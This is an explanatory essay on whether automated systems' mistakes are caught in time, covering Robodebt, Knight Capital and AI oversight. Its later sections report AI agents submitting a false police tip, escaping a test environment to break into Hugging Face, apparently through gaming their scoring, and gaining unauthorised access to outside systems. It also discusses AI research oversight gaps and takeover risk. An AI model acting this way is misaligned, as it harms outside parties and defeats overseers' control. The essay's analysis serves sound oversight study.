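Rules that update automatically can fail in ways their drafters didn't foresee, as the penalties in America's 1990 air-quality law did when the ozone standard changed. Voters also have less say when experts rewrite a rule that representatives approved years before. A legislature could limit this by making each change expire after a year unless legislators vote to keep it. Experts could then act first, while elected representatives would still decide which changes last.

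Emergency orders could also expire, perhaps after 30 days, unless the government publishes its evidence. A 30-day limit would not have helped Anthropic's customers, who got Fable back in less than three weeks. To protect them, the law would have had to require the government to give its reasons within a day or two, and Commerce would have needed staff who could test the claim over a weekend.

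## Whether mistakes can be caught and undone in time

An office that sends out a wrong deadline does lasting harm only if the mistake goes on long enough and nobody can put it right. The number of mistakes that have reached people by the time someone stops them is roughly

mistakes per day × (days to notice + days to stop)

and the lasting harm comes from the share of these that nobody can undo. Suppose a faulty briefing document puts the wrong date into two school appeals letters a day, staff notice after 20 days, and the correction takes another five. By then 50 families have the wrong date. If a fifth of them have missed the real deadline, ten have lost their appeal. If the authority agrees to hear late appeals, none of them has. Institutions can therefore choose to make some mistakes reversible.

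In the formula, mistakes arrive at a steady rate. Delay does far more harm when mistakes spread, as cheating did among the AI agents in Vaid's experiments. Noticing after eight weeks instead of four doubles the number of mistakes if they arrive at a steady rate, but multiplies it by 16 if the number doubles every week. Losing oversight becomes catastrophic only when mistakes spread this widely, or do permanent, large-scale damage, before anyone corrects them.

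### Robodebt and Knight Capital

Robodebt, an automated debt-recovery scheme that Australia's welfare agency ran from 2015 to 2019, used simple arithmetic and no AI. Before the scheme, staff compared the income that people on benefits reported with their tax records and looked into each mismatch before the agency demanded any money. This limited the agency to about 20,000 cases a year. Robodebt removed most of that checking and could start up to 20,000 cases a week.

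The software spread a person's annual income evenly over 26 fortnights, although benefits depended on what people earned in each fortnight. Someone who earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year, then lost the job and claimed benefits, would appear to have earned A$1,000 in every fortnight, including the 13 in which they earned nothing. Unless they could prove otherwise, sometimes with payslips that were years old, the agency treated the apparent overpayment as a debt.

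According to the Federal Court judgment that approved a settlement in 2021, the government had wrongly claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. It refunded the money, cancelled the remaining debts and paid A$112 million in compensation. In 2025 it agreed to pay another A$475 million.

People noticed the fault early. Government lawyers warned in 2014 that averaging might not be lawful, and in March 2017 a tribunal member ruled that averaging did not prove a debt. The government did not appeal or change the scheme, and it stopped relying on averages only in November 2019, when it was about to lose a test case. The Royal Commission's report of July 2023 called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". It recommended giving people affected by automated decisions a clear way to challenge them, and allowing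 independent experts to examine the rules the software applies.

Automation allowed Robodebt to raise so many debts, but the scheme lasted for years because the people who could stop it did not. It is therefore poor evidence that automation moves too fast for anyone to notice its mistakes. Refunds also could not undo all the harm. Two mothers told the commission that their sons had killed themselves after the agency pursued them for debts.

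On the morning of 1 August 2012, staff at Knight Capital, an American stockbroking firm, could not work out how to stop a fault in its trading software. A technician had failed to copy new code to one of eight servers, which left an old, defective function in place. An internal system sent staff 97 emails about the error before trading opened, but nobody acted on them, the American markets regulator later found. While processing 212 customer orders, the software sent out more than four million orders in about 45 minutes, and Knight lost over $460 million. In trying to stop the fault, staff removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which made things worse.

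Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares piled up, but had not connected the limit to anything that could stop the trading. The account ended up with positions worth about $6.65 billion. At the average rate at which those positions grew, the account would have passed its limit in about a second, so an automatic stop could have prevented nearly all of the loss.

Exchanges build in automatic pauses in trading. During the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, one such pause stopped trading in a major futures contract for five seconds, and prices began to recover soon afterwards. American exchanges now stop all share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7% below the previous day's close, unless the fall comes near the end of the day. These 15-minute halts happened four times in March 2020.

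A halt works only if a computer can measure its trigger and stopping is safer than carrying on. Both conditions hold for an agent that answers letters. The education department could make the agent stop after every 50 letters until somebody had read a sample, which would delay replies slightly. But a halt catches only the problems that its trigger measures. A limit on the size of each debt would have done little to stop Robodebt, because most of the individual demands looked ordinary.

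### How long agents' mistakes go unnoticed

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic was testing Claude Haiku 4.5 by having it invent tasks and perform them on randomly chosen web pages. The model submitted a form on a Philadelphia police website indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police learned of this only when Anthropic told them in October, the week the story appeared. They then found the tip in the website's records, marked as spam. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that the authorities criticised the company for taking two months to report it, though by Fortune's dates it took more than 11 weeks.

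The tip wasted almost no police time, but only because the website had filtered it out. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the real-world impact of this and similar cases as minimal. The company suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations, but did so long after the event.

A more serious incident also took about two months to detect. In July 2026, agents in an internal security test at OpenAI escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *AI adoption should not outpace our ability to control it* (Torreggiani, Rogers and Chowdhury, 2026) reports that the agents had opened unauthorised channels in May, but that OpenAI noticed only in mid-July, after Hugging Face had made the break-in public. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, investigated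 and found that roughly 1,200 agents had coordinated with one another. Nobody had told them to attack anyone, and METR thought the attack probably grew out of the agents' attempts to game their scoring system.

Companies usually have a record of what their agents did, but the relevant part can be hard to find. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of security tests and found three cases in which Claude had gained access to outside systems without permission. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that this search, which relied on AI agents, missed a set of transcripts. They contained a fourth case, from January, which the company found only in August.

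Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan narrowed them to 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed, and the search found nothing else as serious. At a minute each, one person would need about 4,000 working years to read all the transcripts, and more than 75 to read just the 9.2 million. People can't search this many transcripts without AI, so how quickly they find a mistake depends on how well AI checks the work of AI systems.

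These delays of two to seven months can't be taken as typical, because companies have little reason to publicise mistakes they catch within minutes, and mistakes nobody has found have no detection time. But they show that complete records and a strong interest in avoiding embarrassment don't guarantee quick detection. Correction can also be incomplete. A company can close the hole an agent used, but it can't be sure of recovering every copy of any data that got out.

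### The oversight gap in AI research

The case people most often call catastrophic is AI that does AI research. Better AI would help build still better AI, and people might lose track of what their systems were doing just as those systems became more powerful. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) defines the "oversight gap" as the difference between the oversight this research needs and the oversight it gets. The paper distinguishes both from oversight capacity, because a company may have people who could review the work but decide not to spend their time on it.

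Suppose a research team makes 50 changes a week to the code that trains its models, and each needs an hour of review. The team has 60 hours available for review but uses only 45, leaving a gap of five hours. AI then raises the number of changes to 200 a week and frees the researchers from writing code, so they have 150 hours for review. If they use 100 of those hours, they review more than twice as much as before, but the gap grows to 100 hours. If a reliable tool could clear 60% of the changes without human review, the rest would need only 80 hours and the gap would close.

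Chan and colleagues expect automation to help oversight in some ways and hinder it in others. AI systems leave detailed logs, and companies can monitor them continuously, which few human employees would accept. AI systems may also come to make fewer errors than people. On the other hand, they produce more work to review, some of it hard for people to understand, and companies may employ fewer researchers who could review it. Each decision also matters more if the next model is a bigger advance than the last. Chan and colleagues don't predict whether the net effect will be good or bad. They propose 14 metrics that would help to show this, including how researchers spend their time and how often AI systems subvert the research process.

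Some evidence comes from open-source AI projects, where code and reviewers' comments are public. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) examines projects from 224 organisations. Between early 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, the amount of code that a typical regular contributor submitted rose by 183%. Human comments per line fell to 36% of their earlier level for changes that showed signs of AI use, and to 46% for other changes.

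These figures suggest that reviewers write about as many comments as before, or slightly more, but spread them over nearly three times as much code. This fits the pattern in science, where people check as much as ever but cover a smaller share of the work. Comments are an imperfect measure of attention, since AI may write longer code that needs fewer remarks per line. Reviewers still formally reviewed about 80% of the changes without detectable AI use. Scrutiny fell much more than approvals did, so a company that counted only approvals would miss most of the decline.

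The leading laboratories may have gone further. Bodkin and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that by August 2026 Claude "led" 26% of the company's research and development work, meaning that it did most of a task from a general request while a person supervised and approved the result. One Anthropic employee described days when everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". A single remark can't show how common this is, but losing track of the work is a different problem from approval fatigue, because the person has to learn the work again rather than just rest.

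### Auditing what people understand

Bodkin and colleagues propose to test that understanding directly through a comprehension audit. Independent experts with long-term access to a laboratory choose a piece of work, such as an experiment or a change to how the company trains a model, and study it without telling the people responsible. The experts then call those people to a meeting at short notice. For up to about 90 minutes, the people responsible have to explain what the work does, why they designed it that way and how it fails. They may use AI to find and display material but not to answer.

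For every important aspect of the design, the code and the process, at least one person must be able to explain it adequately. This doesn't include explaining why a neural network behaves as it does, because no one in the industry fully can. If nobody can give an adequate explanation, the company has to pause any release that depends on the work until somebody understands it. After repeated failures, the unit would lose its authority to release anything and have to withdraw affected releases.

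A fairly small number of audits can reveal a widespread problem. If the people responsible don't understand a quarter of the work, 17 randomly chosen audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one example. If they don't understand 5% of it, the same chance requires 90 audits. Random audits, like the sampling of letters, are good at detecting a general decline but poor at finding the one change that matters most, so the auditors would also pick some work because it looked risky.

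No laboratory has tried comprehension audits, and the grading rules are untested. Staff might cram, which is why they get short notice. Auditors who depend on a laboratory for income or access might pass work they should fail, and competition would push companies to weaken the test. Bodkin and colleagues think outside mandates would be the best protection against this.

People can understand code and still miss a flaw in it, so passing an audit doesn't show that the work is safe. An audit is useful mainly because it comes before the release. A programmer can easily reverse a bad change to ordinary software, but if a flaw has influenced how a model was trained, the company may never notice it, or may have to train the model again. A company can switch off a model that runs on its own servers, as Anthropic did with Fable, but nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded.

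### How fast AI research may accelerate

METR measures AI progress with "time horizons". A model has a one-hour time horizon if it completes half of the tasks that take a skilled person an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that horizons on METR's largely software-based tasks now double about every 3.6 months, or grow about tenfold a year. They had reached about an hour in March 2025 and now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. If this growth continued, the horizon in late 2027 would be about 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks.

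The growth rate of AI time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyses the data and finds that the doubling time changes by less than 10% in every variation, while a systematic error in the estimates of how long tasks take humans could put the horizons off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At the current pace, an error that large would shift the date AI reaches a given horizon by only about four months. Each doubling may not represent the same amount of progress, though. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) finds that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

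AI performs much worse on real research than on METR's tasks. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents finish 46% of the company's two- to four-hour research tasks without help. That suggests a horizon of perhaps three hours, about a ninth of METR's figure. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates of the length of task that AI completes 80% of the time. Those based on METR's chart are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. If AI improved at real work as fast as it does on METR's chart, a factor of 33 would put real work about 18 months behind the chart. Naam thinks AI is improving much more slowly at real work, which would make the delay longer.

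AI models' judgement also lags behind. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI and its staff found none of the designs useful. This is some reassurance that AI will not soon run research by itself, but it also suggests that AI will not soon take over oversight, because designing good tests is a large part of overseeing AI.

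METR also examined how much AI is already speeding up research at Anthropic. It concluded that capabilities are advancing roughly twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times (quoted in Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026). METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI and saw no bottleneck that would prevent more. But it discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to keep it from competitors, so outsiders have to take the conclusion largely on trust. The assessment is still better than a company's own word, since METR saw the evidence and Anthropic let it publish its main conclusions about risk.

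### The intelligence explosion and its bottlenecks

MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI could fit a century of technological progress into a decade, and they expect some decisions in that decade to be very hard to undo. For instance, a small group might use AI to seize power permanently, or the first countries to exploit resources in space might gain a lead that nobody could close. They also reject leaving such problems to wiser AI systems later, because some chances to prevent them will have passed by then.

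Whether AI research could keep accelerating depends on how much each improvement helps to produce the next. Suppose the first doubling of AI's research ability takes six months. If each later doubling takes 80% as long as the one before, even an unlimited number of doublings would fit into 30 months, though some physical limit would end the process first. If each takes 20% longer than the one before, the fifth alone takes more than a year. A modest difference in how fast good ideas run out therefore determines whether progress speeds up dramatically or slows down, and observers can't reliably tell which will happen from two years of faster progress.

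One likely limit is computing power. If researchers spend half of a project waiting for computers to run experiments, AI that does everything else instantly can only double their speed. Going further takes more chips, which need factories and electricity, or better experiments that use fewer chips. AI may well help with both, but building a factory takes years. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) says that its researchers are writing more code and running more experiments, but that overall progress probably won't rise as fast as those figures because research has many potential bottlenecks. Organisations also limit the pace. People at OpenAI still choose the priorities and decide whether to scale up or pause, and even a very capable model would spread through the rest of the economy only as fast as organisations adopted it.

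METR's finding that nothing has yet blocked further acceleration is evidence that these limits do not yet apply. It is much weaker evidence that they won't apply when research runs at ten times its old speed, because a delay that hardly matters today could then take up most of a project's time.

Forecasters disagree widely about how soon automation will arrive. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026, the AI Futures Project expected AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. Later that month, in Dwarkesh Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, the researcher Ege Erdil gave a median estimate of 2040 for full automation. These are different milestones, so the 13-year gap exaggerates the disagreement, but it is still large enough to change what governments can do. The EU's AI Act will have taken more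 than seven years from its proposal until its last high-risk duties take effect. A government could pass and revise such a law before 2040, but would barely have time to start one before the end of 2027.

Erdil, a sceptic, also gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029. A chance that high would justify a lot of preparation if the result might be irreversible, but much less if people could correct what went wrong.

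### From a backlog to a catastrophe

Office automation doesn't lead to catastrophe by itself. The education department could send out wrong deadlines for ten years without endangering anyone outside the school system. But its problem arises the same way as the laboratories' does, when work grows faster than the time people spend understanding it. Evidence from offices, courts and open-source projects shows this happening. There is also evidence that agents do harmful things nobody asked for and that companies can take months to notice. Some evidence also suggests that AI is speeding up AI research at Anthropic, though most of the detail is secret.

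The remaining steps are forecasts. AI research would have to keep accelerating until people could no longer follow it. The resulting systems would have to pursue aims that conflict with people's interests, and then do something irreversible. The Hugging Face incident makes the conflict of aims easier to believe, since the agents acted against the interests of everyone involved. But it ended once people knew about it, and it is not evidence that AI could resist being shut down or cause damage from which a society could not recover.

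Estimates of the overall risk depend heavily on how likely people think each of those three steps is. If each has a 50% chance, given the ones before it, the chance of all three is about 13%. At 80% each it is 51%, and at 20% each it is less than 1%. No experiment has measured any of these probabilities, so people who accept the same evidence can reasonably reach very different estimates.

An office can learn how often it makes mistakes by making and correcting them. That doesn't work for irreversible mistakes, so laboratories have to learn from near misses, and only from the ones they find. OpenAI took two months to notice what its agents were doing, and that delay is therefore more worrying than the damage the agents did.
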